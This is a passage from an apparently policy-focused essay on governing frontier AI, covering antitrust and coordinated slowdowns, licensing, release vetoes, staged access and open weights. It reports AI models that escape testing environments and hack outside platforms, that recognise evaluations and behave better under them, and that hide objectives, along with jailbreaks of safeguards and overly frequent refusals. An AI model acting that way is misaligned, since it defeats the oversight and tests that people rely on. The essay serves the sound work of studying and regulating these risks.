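| Voluntary | Each developer decides alone, under public pressure | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Contract | Developers agree to pause if any party's model fails a test | Considerable, because a court could treat it as an output restriction |
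| Shared auditor | Each developer separately promises the same auditor that it will pause when told | Uncertain, though objective tests would help to justify it |
| Legal requirement | A law or regulation orders the pause | None for complying |

A voluntary pause carries the least legal risk for a company, but it gives rivals no assurance. A contract would give them much more assurance but carries the most legal risk. Only a legal requirement offers both assurance to rivals and legal protection, which is a strong reason to prefer binding rules to a private agreement.

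An agreement to restrict competition may violate antitrust law even if the parties claim it is good for safety. In 1978 the Supreme Court struck down the National Society of Professional Engineers' ban on competitive bidding, which the society had defended by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous buildings. The Court rejected the idea that competition itself was harmful. AI developers who agreed to slow down would be making a rather similar argument.

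Felstead suggests new legislation modelled on existing laws for joint research and information sharing, along with clearer guidance from regulators. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act is one possible model. If companies register a joint research venture under it, courts judge the venture by the rule of reason, and companies that lose a case owe actual damages instead of the usual triple damages. A 2015 cybersecurity law went further and exempted the sharing of cyber threat information from antitrust law. Congress could write a similar exemption for sharing information about AI incidents without letting companies agree to limit what they sell.

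The developers have asked for much more than that. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad antitrust exemption that would let them coordinate a slowdown. The administration suspected they wanted to keep competitors out. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Federal Trade Commission chair Andrew Ferguson also doubted their sincerity. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

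These critics are right that a limit on new models would tend to preserve the lead of whoever was ahead when it began. But they object to private control of the limit more than to the limit itself, and a regulator could set the terms after hearing from smaller companies and customers.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, put a question to antitrust experts for *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most of those who answered opposed a special exemption but saw value in guidance. Several suggested that the Justice Department issue business review letters, which tell companies whether it intends to challenge a specific plan. The responses were few and anonymous, so they are weak evidence of what the profession thinks. Still, a letter about a narrow agreement would be quicker than an act of Congress, and it would show how much of the difficulty was legal. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination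 Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks existing law leaves companies more room for joint safety work than the argument over a waiver suggests.

Guidance would not stop private lawsuits, however. AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports that an antitrust suit in September accused the four companies of coordinating to slow AI development, potentially at the expense of paying subscribers. The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement, because companies may legally reach the same decision independently, but a suit can discourage cooperation even if it fails.

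### What followed the September endorsements?

In June 2026, Anthropic called for a way for developers to slow down together, and on 12 September Amodei published his three-step plan. First, each frontier company would admit embedded evaluators. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law prevented this. Finally, democratic governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

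Amodei had changed his mind about the pace because AI development had been speeding up since roughly the summer, as AI increasingly helped to build its successors, and because the Hugging Face incident had shown what misaligned agents might do. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet. The plan would not halt training, but Amodei thought an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger.

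The plan's reception was the best news in years for advocates of coordination. As Berkowitz recounts, Musk wrote "Dario is right" within about an hour, although he had pointedly stayed out of earlier industry-wide calls to slow down. OpenAI's Sam Altman agreed the same afternoon, and by evening Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had endorsed the direction while saying that the details needed work. In the assurance game, such statements should make each company think the others are more likely to hold back. But the effect should be small, because the statements are so easy to make.

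David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and said that if they didn't, it would expose their support for a slowdown as a bid for regulatory capture. That test is too harsh, because a company in an assurance game can sincerely want a joint slowdown and still refuse to go first. But Sacks was right that companies could do some of this immediately, and Altman agreed. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman said that OpenAI would also bring in embedded evaluators and did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption to work on safety.

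By early December the first step of the plan had begun. Anthropic had evaluators inside the company, and the signatories of the White House Accord had pledged to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The second step, the joint slowdown, had not happened. OpenAI and Anthropic had each paused or postponed some of their work, but each chose its own dates and conditions, and the developers had announced no common limit on the speed of progress.

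There was also little sign of a slower pace in the autumn. Citing METR's analysis, AP (2026) reported on 5 November that Anthropic was developing its AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. The analysis came before the delays Anthropic announced at the end of November, so it cannot show whether they worked.

Karpf (2026) argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the industry should not set the pace of AI development, least of all the leading company. Amodei partly concedes this in his own plan, where he asks governments to require other companies to do what Anthropic had volunteered to do. Three months of voluntary effort produced evaluators at one company and separate pauses, which suggests that the companies will not get much further without such a requirement.

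### What will companies share, and with whom?

On 5 December 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic jointly disclosed that they had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to their statement (Anthropic, 2026), their researchers found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The companies told the US government first and consulted it about what to reveal and when. They are withholding their methods and exact timelines, and have restricted access to the findings. They also plan to move their own systems to newer, unaffected encryption standards by the first half of 2027.

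This is close to how an information-sharing compact should work. The government received the secrets, the public received a warning, and neither company used the discovery to embarrass the other. But the case was unusually easy, because both companies rely on the same encryption as everyone else, and neither gave up a product or told the other how to build a better model.

In their joint statement, the companies did not announce a pause in the research itself. They argued that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act, and they cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate research would not prevent adversaries from making similar discoveries. They also pointed out that labs outside the United States are doing research too. A pause agreed between two companies would not ensure that anyone else paused. The companies promised instead to strengthen the safeguards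 that keep their models from helping to develop new attacks on widely used cryptography.

Anthropic was much less forthcoming about its research speed. METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that the company had redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could accelerate other developers.

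That may well be true, and it would be a good reason for secrecy. If the evidence revealed how Anthropic had sped up its research, publishing it could have helped every rival do the same. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a race can also become more dangerous when teams know more about one another's capabilities. But the redactions could also hide bad news, and a competitor deciding whether to slow down cannot check whether they do.

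METR's terms partly solved this problem. METR could freely publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it had the right to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its findings depended on that material. Rivals thus had to trust METR's judgement but not Anthropic's. However, some of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and even METR was unsure which was right. A compact could improve on this by letting a government body see the redacted evidence and decide whether each redaction was justified, instead of leaving that decision to the company.

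### Would a single project solve the problem?

Merging the developers would remove the assurance problem between them, because one director could order every team to slow down. Competition law generally lets one organisation limit its own output, although the merger itself might be illegal unless Congress authorised it. The director would still have to wonder whether developers outside the project, including foreign ones, would slow down too.

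People within one organisation don't always share safety information, though. The night before the space shuttle Challenger launched in 1986, engineers at a contractor warned that cold weather might make the rubber seals in its booster rockets fail. Their managers overruled them, and the senior NASA officials who approved the launch never heard about the argument. The shuttle broke apart and all seven astronauts died. NASA had no American rival racing it to orbit, and its staff and contractors were nominally working towards the same goal.

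A national AI project would probably also divide its work into compartments to guard against spies, as the Manhattan Project did. A team that noticed its model deceiving it might have no way to warn another team training a similar one. Embedded evaluators would be as useful there as in a private company, but they might be less free to speak. METR could at least tell the public that Anthropic had withheld evidence, but a classified project could forbid its evaluators to reveal even that.

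## Can licensing offset the added risk of misaligned AI from more developers?

Licensing could offset most of the added risk if the required tests caught nearly all misaligned models and the regulator limited how many models developers trained. Nobody has yet shown that alignment tests are that reliable. If misaligned models can pass them, a single project that trains fewer models is safer in this respect.

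### The urn argument

The critic who answered Hadshar and Davidson on the forum wants developers to build new AIs as rarely as possible, and to inspect each one carefully before anyone builds another. Better alignment research makes each new AI less likely to be misaligned, but some risk remains every time, even if developers face no competitive pressure.

If each draw has a chance p of producing a misaligned system, the chance that all n draws come out aligned is (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one misaligned system is therefore

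1 − (1 − p)^n

With p at 5%, an illustrative figure, one project runs a 5% risk and five projects run a 22.6% risk.

The formula holds only if the projects' risks are independent, and they probably aren't, because developers use similar data and methods and hire one another's staff. If all the risk came from a flaw in their common methods, the projects would all fail together, and five would carry the same 5% risk as one. The risk is probably only partly shared. If about half of each project's risk came from a common flaw and half from its own mistakes, the risk with five projects would be about 14%.

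Developers also differ in how careful they are. Suppose four of them each run a 2% risk and a fifth runs a 20% risk. Their combined risk is 26%, but it falls to 8% without the fifth. Keeping out careless developers may be the most useful thing licensing could do, because a careless organisation is probably easier to recognise than a misaligned model.

### How a licence would work

The law would first have to define who needs a licence. In its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) proposes covering developers whose models take more than 10^25 operations to train, if they also earn more than $500 million a year from AI or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The spending test would cover a well-funded laboratory with nothing to sell yet. But a company that spent $900 million and earned little would be exempt, however capable its model was.

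Before a large training run, the developer would have to show the regulator how it planned to protect the weights, how smaller versions of the model had behaved in tests, and which results would make it stop. Anthropic's framework has no such step. A California state report comes closer, though its recommendations are not law. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the report recommends independent testing at every stage of training, development and deployment, and a power to cap recursive self-improvement.

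The developer would then test the trained model before its own staff used it, especially to build the next model. Under Anthropic's framework, developers would publish a risk report every six months covering any internal model substantially riskier than the ones they sell. That is too infrequent to replace testing before use, since staff could use a misaligned model for months before it appeared in a report.

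An independent evaluator would test the model again before release. Anthropic proposes giving evaluators the developer's unredacted risk report and access to its most capable models, and letting them publish their disagreements. To stop developers from choosing a lenient evaluator, a government agency could rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random. A common industry fund could pay them. California has begun to organise the supply of evaluators through two laws that its governor lists as recently signed. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organisations, and AB 1405 creates a registry of AI auditors.

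Licensing would require a developer to wait for the regulator's approval before releasing a model. Under Anthropic's framework, the agency would have to intervene to stop a release. It could do so if a developer skipped an evaluation, used an unqualified evaluator or gave the evaluator too little access, or if an assessment found a significant risk of catastrophe. One proposed safeguard would bar the agency from acting on its own view of the risk. This would protect companies from arbitrary decisions, but it would also prevent officials from acting if a qualified evaluator wrongly passed a model.

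Monitoring would continue after approval. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much of the company's AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. Embedded evaluators would check these figures. A regulator could base licence conditions on the figures, for example by requiring a new review whenever AI took over a much larger share of the research.

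Finally, the regulator would need the power to revoke a licence and shut down a model already in use. A bipartisan bill sponsored by Representative Ted Lieu would let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). The California report recommends a similar power for the state, though neither power would help much once a model had copied itself elsewhere.

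Proposals that sound like licensing can be much weaker than licensing. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) considers the draft bill Anthropic circulated in October much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill from Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan.

### How much would the tests reduce the risk?

Suppose the tests stop 80% of misaligned models (this figure is also invented). Each training run then has a 1% chance, rather than 5%, of producing a misaligned model that is put into use. The table shows the chance that this happens at least once.

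| Number of trainings | No tests | Tests stop 80% | Tests stop 96% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 1% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 22.6% | 4.9% | 1% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 9.6% | 2% |

Five developers that each train one model under these tests run a 4.9% risk, about the same as one unchecked project. But a single project could use the same tests, which would cut its risk to 1%. The five developers would match that only if their tests stopped 96% of misaligned models.

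A single project has this advantage only if it trains fewer models. If it trained ten, its risk would be 9.6%, the same as for five developers training two each and almost twice that for five developers training one each. The risk depends on the number of risky training runs and the quality of the tests. A regulator could limit training runs by issuing a fixed number of permits each year, though developers would fight over who got them.

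A single project would probably find it easier to refrain from training new models, but its government might want them for the army, the health service and competition with China. Private companies train many models now, although the risks of misalignment would not be fully independent among models built from the same base.

Licensing might also reduce the number of developers by making entry expensive. Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* predicted that Anthropic would be accused of wanting strict rules to lock in its dominance. Having fewer developers would be a benefit on the urn argument alone, but it would also move the industry closer to a monopoly.

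The arithmetic leaves out that a developer whose model fails will probably train another and try again. Retrying barely matters if only 5% of models are misaligned, because the chance of ending up with a misaligned model in use rises from 1% to 1.04%. But if half of them are misaligned, the chance rises from 10% to almost 17%.

Worse, the developer might adjust the failed model until it passes. This could remove the behaviour that the tests detect but leave the underlying goal intact. A licence should therefore require the developer to explain the failure before resubmitting the model.

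### What if every model fools the same tests?

An 80% success rate could mean that each misaligned model has an independent 20% chance of passing the tests. It could also mean an 80% chance that the tests catch every misaligned model and a 20% chance that they catch none, because all the models have learned to recognise the tests.

With five developers, the chance that at least one misaligned model gets through is 4.9% if the tests fail independently for each model and 4.5% if they fail for all models at once. But the chance that two or more get through is higher when the tests fail for all models at once, at about 0.45% instead of 0.1%. If two or more did get through, there would be fewer aligned systems to help against them.

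If misaligned models had learned to pass the tests, the risk would return to 22.6% with five developers and 5% with a single project. The regulator might not notice, because these models would get the same results as aligned ones.

Using different kinds of tests would reduce the risk. If a second evaluator used unrelated methods and caught half of what the first missed, the risk with five developers would fall from 4.9% to 2.5%. A second evaluator using the same methods might catch nothing more. Evaluators should also keep some tests secret so developers cannot train their models to pass them.

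### Can good systems make up for a bad one?

Davidson replied to the critic that one responsible developer might make the whole field safer. It could discover and share an alignment method that works on much more capable models, show by experiment that standard training produces systems that seek power, or prove that safe practices can also be profitable. The critic thought the first achievement would have a 75% chance of meaningfully changing the risk of catastrophe, the second a 30% chance, and the third a 20% chance.

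The urn formula also applies to good discoveries. If each of five developers had an independent 40% chance of finding a reliable alignment method, the chance of at least one succeeding would be 92%. At the same odds, a single project would have only a 40% chance, though it might do better by pooling the best researchers. Davidson would rather have five projects of which two had solved alignment than one project with a two-in-five chance of solving it.

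But a discovery helps the other developers only if they learn about it in time and use it. The critic doubted that a company would give valuable secrets to its competitors, or that customers would reward it for being aligned. The critic also expected that fewer than 500 people could check the technical argument that a system was aligned. Davidson replied that everyone else could defer to a trusted agency.

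A licensing authority could be that agency. It could check a new method once and then require every licensed developer to use it, which would also address the worry that rivals wouldn't adopt it. The law would have to provide payment for the inventor, or companies would have a reason to hide their best safety work. Even so, the method would come too late for any misaligned model already in use.

Aligned systems might also contain a misaligned one, for example by finding and fixing the security flaws it would exploit. Suppose the other developers' systems contain it with probability c, while a single project has no comparable system to contain its own. If tests stop 80% of misaligned models, the five developers' risk of catastrophe is 4.9% × (1 − c), compared with 1% for the single project. The risks are equal when c is about 80%. The five developers' risk is about a quarter of the single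 project's if c is 95%, and about five times as high if c is zero.

This is why the urn argument depends heavily on whether defence has the edge. If offence dominates, c is close to zero, one bad draw can be fatal, and extra aligned systems offer little protection. If defence is strongly favoured, the extra systems can more than make up for the extra draws. But if all the developers' models had fooled the same tests, the defenders might be misaligned too.

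Davidson expected the good apple to outweigh the bad one at 2024 capabilities and for a few years after, but thought this could reverse once AI could design world-ending weapons. This seems reasonable, and it suggests that a regulator should require stronger evidence and allow fewer training runs as models improve.

### Are today's alignment tests good enough?

Today's tests can justify refusing a licence, but passing them is weak evidence that a model is safe. Their most valuable effect in 2026 was probably that they led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. A regulator with the same test results could have blocked the model.

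How much evaluators can find depends on their access. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden goal, then asked four teams to investigate it. The three teams that could study the model's weights and training data found the goal. The fourth team, which could only use the model as a customer would, did not. A licensing law should therefore give evaluators access to the model's internals and training records.

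The teams also had reason to suspect a problem, and the model had not become misaligned on its own. One that did might be much better at hiding its goals.

Needham and colleagues reported in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025) that leading models distinguished tests from ordinary use far better than chance, though not as well as people did. Volkswagen's engineers programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions during laboratory tests. An AI model could similarly learn to behave better during tests, even if nobody intended it to.

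This makes good results hard to interpret. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (2025), Apollo Research and OpenAI reduced the rate of covert misbehaviour in OpenAI's o3 model from 13% to 0.4%. But the model also became more likely to recognise the tests, which may explain part of the improvement. Apollo Research also tested Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before its release in February 2026. The model's outputs mentioned being tested so often that Apollo thought it could learn little about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

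Testing a model can be dangerous even before its release. The Governor of California refers to dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped their testing environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the hack by OpenAI's system, and that Scott Wiener, who wrote the law, called the omission a mistake. A licence required only at release would also fail to cover incidents during testing.

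It would also be hard to prove that tests stop 80% of misaligned models. One approach is to deliberately train some models to be misaligned and see how many the evaluators catch. If they caught 16 out of 20, the measured rate would be 80%, but the usual 95% confidence interval would run from about 56% to 94%. With five developers at 5% risk each, the chance of at least one misaligned model getting through would be 10.5% at the low end of that interval and 1.4% at the high end. The deliberately misaligned models might also be easier to catch than models that became misaligned by accident.

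A regulator should therefore not rely on alignment tests alone. It could also require precautions that would work even if a model were misaligned, such as restricting what the model can access, recording its actions and having people approve the most consequential ones. Evaluators could test these controls by instructing a model to break them, but a more capable model might still find a way round the controls that the test model had missed.

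### Do compute thresholds still catch the right models?

Existing laws mostly use computing-power thresholds to decide which models are dangerous enough to regulate, though these thresholds are already becoming less useful. They are convenient because a developer can estimate how much computing a training run will need before it starts, whereas it can test the model's abilities only afterwards.

Anthropic's chief science officer reported in December that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used less than 10^26 operations (Kaplan 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). The California and New York laws set their threshold at 10^26 operations. A company with at least one larger model still has duties under those laws, but many of its most important models may fall outside the rules for frontier models.

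An Anthropic employee clarified that the low figure includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform*, a LessWrong post (backslashN, 2026). A reader replied that Anthropic's very largest models may still have used more than 10^26 operations. The European threshold of 10^25 operations probably still covers most frontier models, though Anthropic says many of its models used considerably less than 10^26.

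Kaplan attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms. As algorithms improve, developers can reach the same capability with less computation, so a fixed compute threshold misses a growing number of dangerous models. If the computation needed for a given capability fell by three-quarters each year (an invented rate), matching a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would take about 6 × 10^24 in two years, below even the European threshold.

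This weakens licensing because more organisations could afford to train dangerous models. That would mean more draws in the urn formula, and the extra draws would come from developers that no regulator had inspected. A single project would face the same problem, since its government would also have to find and stop everyone else.

Lowering the threshold would cover more of these models, but also many harmless ones. Anthropic's revenue and spending tests would exempt most small developers, but that would include a small company with an unusually efficient method. Anthropic suggests moving over time to a threshold based on capabilities. That would match the danger better, but a developer might not know it needed a licence until it had trained the model.

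OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested that developers adopt common limits based on pretraining loss and other measurements, and not cross a limit until they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. It is a better guide to capability than computing power because it reflects improvements in algorithms. Researchers can also use it to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining.

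But Kaplan points out that loss does not measure the effect of reinforcement learning, which teaches models skills such as writing code and solving scientific problems. A developer could stay within a loss limit and still make its model much more dangerous in that later stage.

A regulator would probably do best to combine these measures. It could license any organisation that controls a very large amount of computing power, whatever the size of its individual training runs, and use early test results to decide which models need closer inspection. Computing power still matters for this purpose because developers need it for experiments as well as the final training run. Kaplan calls it "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

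### What aircraft certification can teach

Amodei's model for AI regulation is the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). To sell a new airliner in the United States, a manufacturer needs a type certificate for the design. It agrees with the FAA on which safety rules apply, submits its drawings and analyses, and uses ground and flight tests to show that the design complies. The FAA also approves the factory and each finished aircraft. It can later order repairs or ground the whole fleet.

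Flying is now very safe, probably in part because aircraft must be certified. But certification failed badly with the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA approved in March 2017. Boeing had added software called MCAS that could push the aircraft's nose down based on readings from a single sensor. Faulty readings activated it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

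Boeing was under pressure to compete with the Airbus A320neo and wanted to avoid expensive new pilot training. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. During development, Boeing made MCAS much more powerful, but key FAA officials did not learn of the change. AI developers also keep changing their models after the first tests, so a licence would need to require that people the developer doesn't employ test the model again after any major change.

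The FAA was also slow to use its power to ground the aircraft. After the first crash, it estimated that the fleet could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime if Boeing did not fix the problem. It issued instructions to pilots and let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. After the second crash, it waited three days to ground the fleet, and by then most other countries had already done so. An AI regulator would do better to decide in advance which findings automatically suspend a licence, so that officials do not have to choose between safety and protecting an important company during a crisis.

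AI would be harder to certify than aircraft. Engineers understand flight much better than anyone understands the inside of a large AI model, and a model, unlike an airliner, may behave better when it recognises that it is being tested. The 737 MAX took about five years from application to certificate, which is longer than the useful life of most AI models. Aviation regulators also learn from crashes, but the worst AI accidents might leave nobody alive to learn from them. Amodei accepts that the comparison with aircraft may not last. He thinks the most powerful systems could come to resemble nuclear materials usable in weapons and might then need stricter rules.

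The 737 MAX is also mixed evidence for a single project. Boeing has been the only American manufacturer of large airliners since it merged with McDonnell Douglas in 1997, and the FAA depended heavily on its expertise. Competition from Airbus encouraged Boeing to cut corners, but the lack of another American manufacturer made it harder for the government to be strict. Officials overseeing a national AI project could face the same difficulty.

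## Can rules stop one developer from releasing a dangerous model?

Rules can probably stop a domestic developer from releasing a dangerous model if someone outside the company has to approve the release first. They do much less to prevent a foreign developer from publishing a comparable model a few months later, someone from stealing the weights, or a model from causing harm before its release. A single project in one country would struggle with the same three cases.

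### The most optimistic judgement wins

Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) formalize the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Several well-meaning people each estimate the value of a step that any one of them could take alone. Their average estimate may be very accurate, but whether someone takes the step depends on the highest estimate, which tends to be further from the true value in a larger group.

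In the model, each person sees the true value plus a random error, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and acts if the result is above zero. If the true value is −1, each person has a 16% chance of wrongly acting. With four people, the chance that at least one acts is about 50%.

Rabbits in Australia are a real example. Many people could have released them into the countryside before 1859, when a grazier named Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two for hunting. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but they multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland.

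The unilateralist's curse is easy to confuse with the risk from repeated misalignment draws because both follow the same formula. Repeated draws involve different systems, and each new one might be misaligned however wisely its developer judges it. The curse comes from differences in judgment, so it could arise even if five developers had identical models. If all five deferred to one decision-maker, the curse would disappear, but if they had built different systems, there would still be five chances of misalignment.

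### What a veto adds

Suppose five developers each have a model that would do serious harm if released, and each has an independent 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe. (The error rates in these examples are invented.) The chance that at least one releases its model is 1 − 0.9^5, or 41%.

If a reviewer could block any release and had an independent 10% chance of making the same mistake, a harmful release would require both an optimistic developer and a mistaken reviewer, so the chance would fall to 4.1%. This assumes that the reviewer makes one judgement about this type of model. If the reviewer judged each developer's application independently, the chance would be 4.9%.

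Five developers with an outside reviewer are safer than a single project without one, which would release the model 10% of the time. Giving the single project a reviewer too would cut its risk to 1%. For the five developers to match that, their reviewer's error rate would have to fall to about 2.4%.

The reviewer will also block some safe models. If developers and reviewers misjudge safe models 10% of the time too, the public loses 10% of safe models with five developers and a reviewer. It loses 19% with a single project and a reviewer, because the project can withhold a model or the reviewer can block it, and no other developer can offer a substitute.

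The calculation changes if developers and reviewers share a blind spot. Suppose there is a 5% chance that a dangerous model passes everyone's tests, and the rest of each party's 10% chance of error comes from independent mistakes. The chance of a harmful release is then 6.2% with five developers and a reviewer, and 5.3% with a single project and a reviewer. Most of the benefit of having fewer developers disappears, because the main danger is a shared mistake.

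### Who should decide?

A veto by one reviewer is only one way to replace each developer's own choice. The table compares several, again assuming that everyone has an independent 10% chance of misjudging a model, whether it is safe or dangerous.

| Who decides | Harmful model released | Safe model withheld |
|---|---|---|
| Each of five developers alone | 41% | 0.001% |
| Five developers, with one reviewer's veto | 4.1% | 10% |
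| Five developers, with a veto by the majority of three reviewers | 1.1% | 2.8% |
| Majority vote of the five developers | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Five developers who must all agree | 0.001% | 41% |
| Single project alone | 10% | 10% |
| Single project, with one reviewer's veto | 1% | 19% |

A majority vote among developers does very well in the table, and Bostrom and colleagues find that voting comes close to the best possible result. But they assume that voters care only about the common good. AI companies would have a commercial reason to vote against a rival's model, and they would have to examine it first, which the rival would strongly oppose. An agreement to abide by the vote could also break antitrust law. A company that thought such a model too dangerous to build might not get a vote, which would tilt the result towards release.

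A panel of three independent reviewers keeps much of the advantage of voting without asking competitors to judge one another. It is nearly as safe as a single project with one reviewer and withholds far fewer safe models. The reviewers would need to work separately and use different methods, or the panel would be no better than one reviewer.

Giving many bodies a veto would create the opposite problem, because the most pessimistic body would decide. Bostrom and colleagues compare this to the United Nations Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block a resolution. If the federal government and several states could each block a model, they would often block even the safest ones. This is a good reason to give the power to block models to one body, even if states keep their other AI laws.

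The Senate's draft bill would let companies challenge a block in federal court. Suppose every blocked developer appealed, and the court overturned 80% of mistaken blocks and 20% of correct ones. The share of safe models withheld would fall from 10% to 2%, but the chance of a harmful release would rise from 4.1% to about 11%. Judges would do less damage if they checked only whether the regulator had evidence and followed its own procedures, and left the technical judgement to the regulator. The block should also stay in force during the appeal, since upholding it would have little effect if the developer had already published the model's weights.

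Developers could correct for the unilateralist's curse without a regulator. Bostrom and colleagues calculate that when four people could each act, each should hold back unless the step looks at least one standard deviation better than neutral. If only one developer wants to release a model, it should suspect that it has made a mistake. This is good advice, but the developer most confident in its own judgement is the least likely to follow it.

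### Releasing a model in stages

With staged access, a developer gives a model first to a few trusted users, then to others as its safeguards improve. Anthropic initially gave Claude Mythos Preview to a handful of organisations because it thought no existing safeguards were good enough for wider use. It released a public model of the same class less than three months later, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

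That public model was Claude Fable 5. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some safeguards removed, to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure companies. If a Fable user asked about certain dangerous subjects, a weaker model answered instead. Anthropic wrote in *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions, and that the safeguards sometimes flagged harmless requests.

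The company later loosened some of these restrictions. In August it cut the number of biology requests it blocked by about 85%, though it still barred work such as virology and toxicology (Constantin, *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). With the 5.2 versions in November, it let organisations apply for access to Mythos through verification programmes for cybersecurity and the life sciences (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026).

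Staged access limits the harm from mistakes, because an early error affects few people and the developer can reverse it. A reviewer could also approve a model for vetted laboratories instead of banning it, which would preserve more of its good uses. But Anthropic chose these stages itself, and a more optimistic company with the same model could have skipped them. Staged access therefore solves the problem of unilateral release only if an outsider decides when each stage begins.

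### When Washington blocked a model

Congress has not passed a law that lets the government block unsafe models, but in June 2026 the government used export controls to do much the same thing. It ordered Anthropic to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 by foreign nationals, including the company's own foreign employees, three days after Fable 5 came out. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone to be sure of complying.

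The government's letter gave no specific details of its concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The company understood that officials were worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. It said the jailbreak had revealed only minor, known software flaws, which other public models could find without one. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, adds that the concern came from Amazon researchers, who had also got Fable to produce a working attack in one case.

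The Commerce Department lifted the restrictions on 30 June after a review (Miller 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). By then Anthropic had built a new filter that stopped the technique more than 99% of the time, though it also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

The episode is decent evidence that a government can act fast and get better safeguards in return. It also shows how much harm a clumsy block can do. Customers lost access to the models for more than two weeks, as did defenders using Mythos to fix security flaws, though the government restored access to Mythos early for some American infrastructure organisations. A company also can't easily fix the problem or appeal if it doesn't know why officials have blocked its model. A law that lets officials block models should require them to give reasons, at least in classified form,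 and allow partial blocks.

The order worked because Anthropic controlled access to its models. If it had published the weights on 9 June, it could not have stopped others from running the models on 12 June.

### What if anyone can download the weights?

A developer that keeps its weights private can watch for misuse, ban users and repair its safeguards. Once it publishes the weights, it loses these options permanently, as Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) explains in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Training a model to refuse harmful requests helps little, because anyone with the weights can often undo that training easily. DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused some of AISI's hacking tasks, and the testers handled the refusals by asking again a few times.

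Some open models rarely refuse dangerous requests. The nonprofit SaferAI gave GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, a set of tasks in offensive hacking and potentially dangerous biology, and the model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 refused so often that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking test. Another nonprofit, Far.ai, found hundreds of jailbreaks that worked broadly on closed models from xAI and Google, but those companies can patch their models.

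Reviewers should therefore be stricter with open weights and should test them with the safeguards removed, since criminals would use that version. They have to do this before publication. The White House's voluntary reviews reportedly don't cover open models, even though those releases are the hardest to undo.

The case for open release is nonetheless strong for most models. People can run them privately, adapt them to unusual needs and rely on them without fear that a company will withdraw them. Some safety research requires access to the weights. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) describes two groups that did not ask permission for their work: a New Zealand broadcaster building speech models for Māori, a language with almost no commercial market, and East African farmers diagnosing cassava disease on phones without a signal.

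Open models can also help defenders. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself when OpenAI's agents attacked it, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems that stop one attack can stop millions more. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos considers this overstated because attackers adapt faster than defenders. For example, a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week, which is too fast for a hospital to match.

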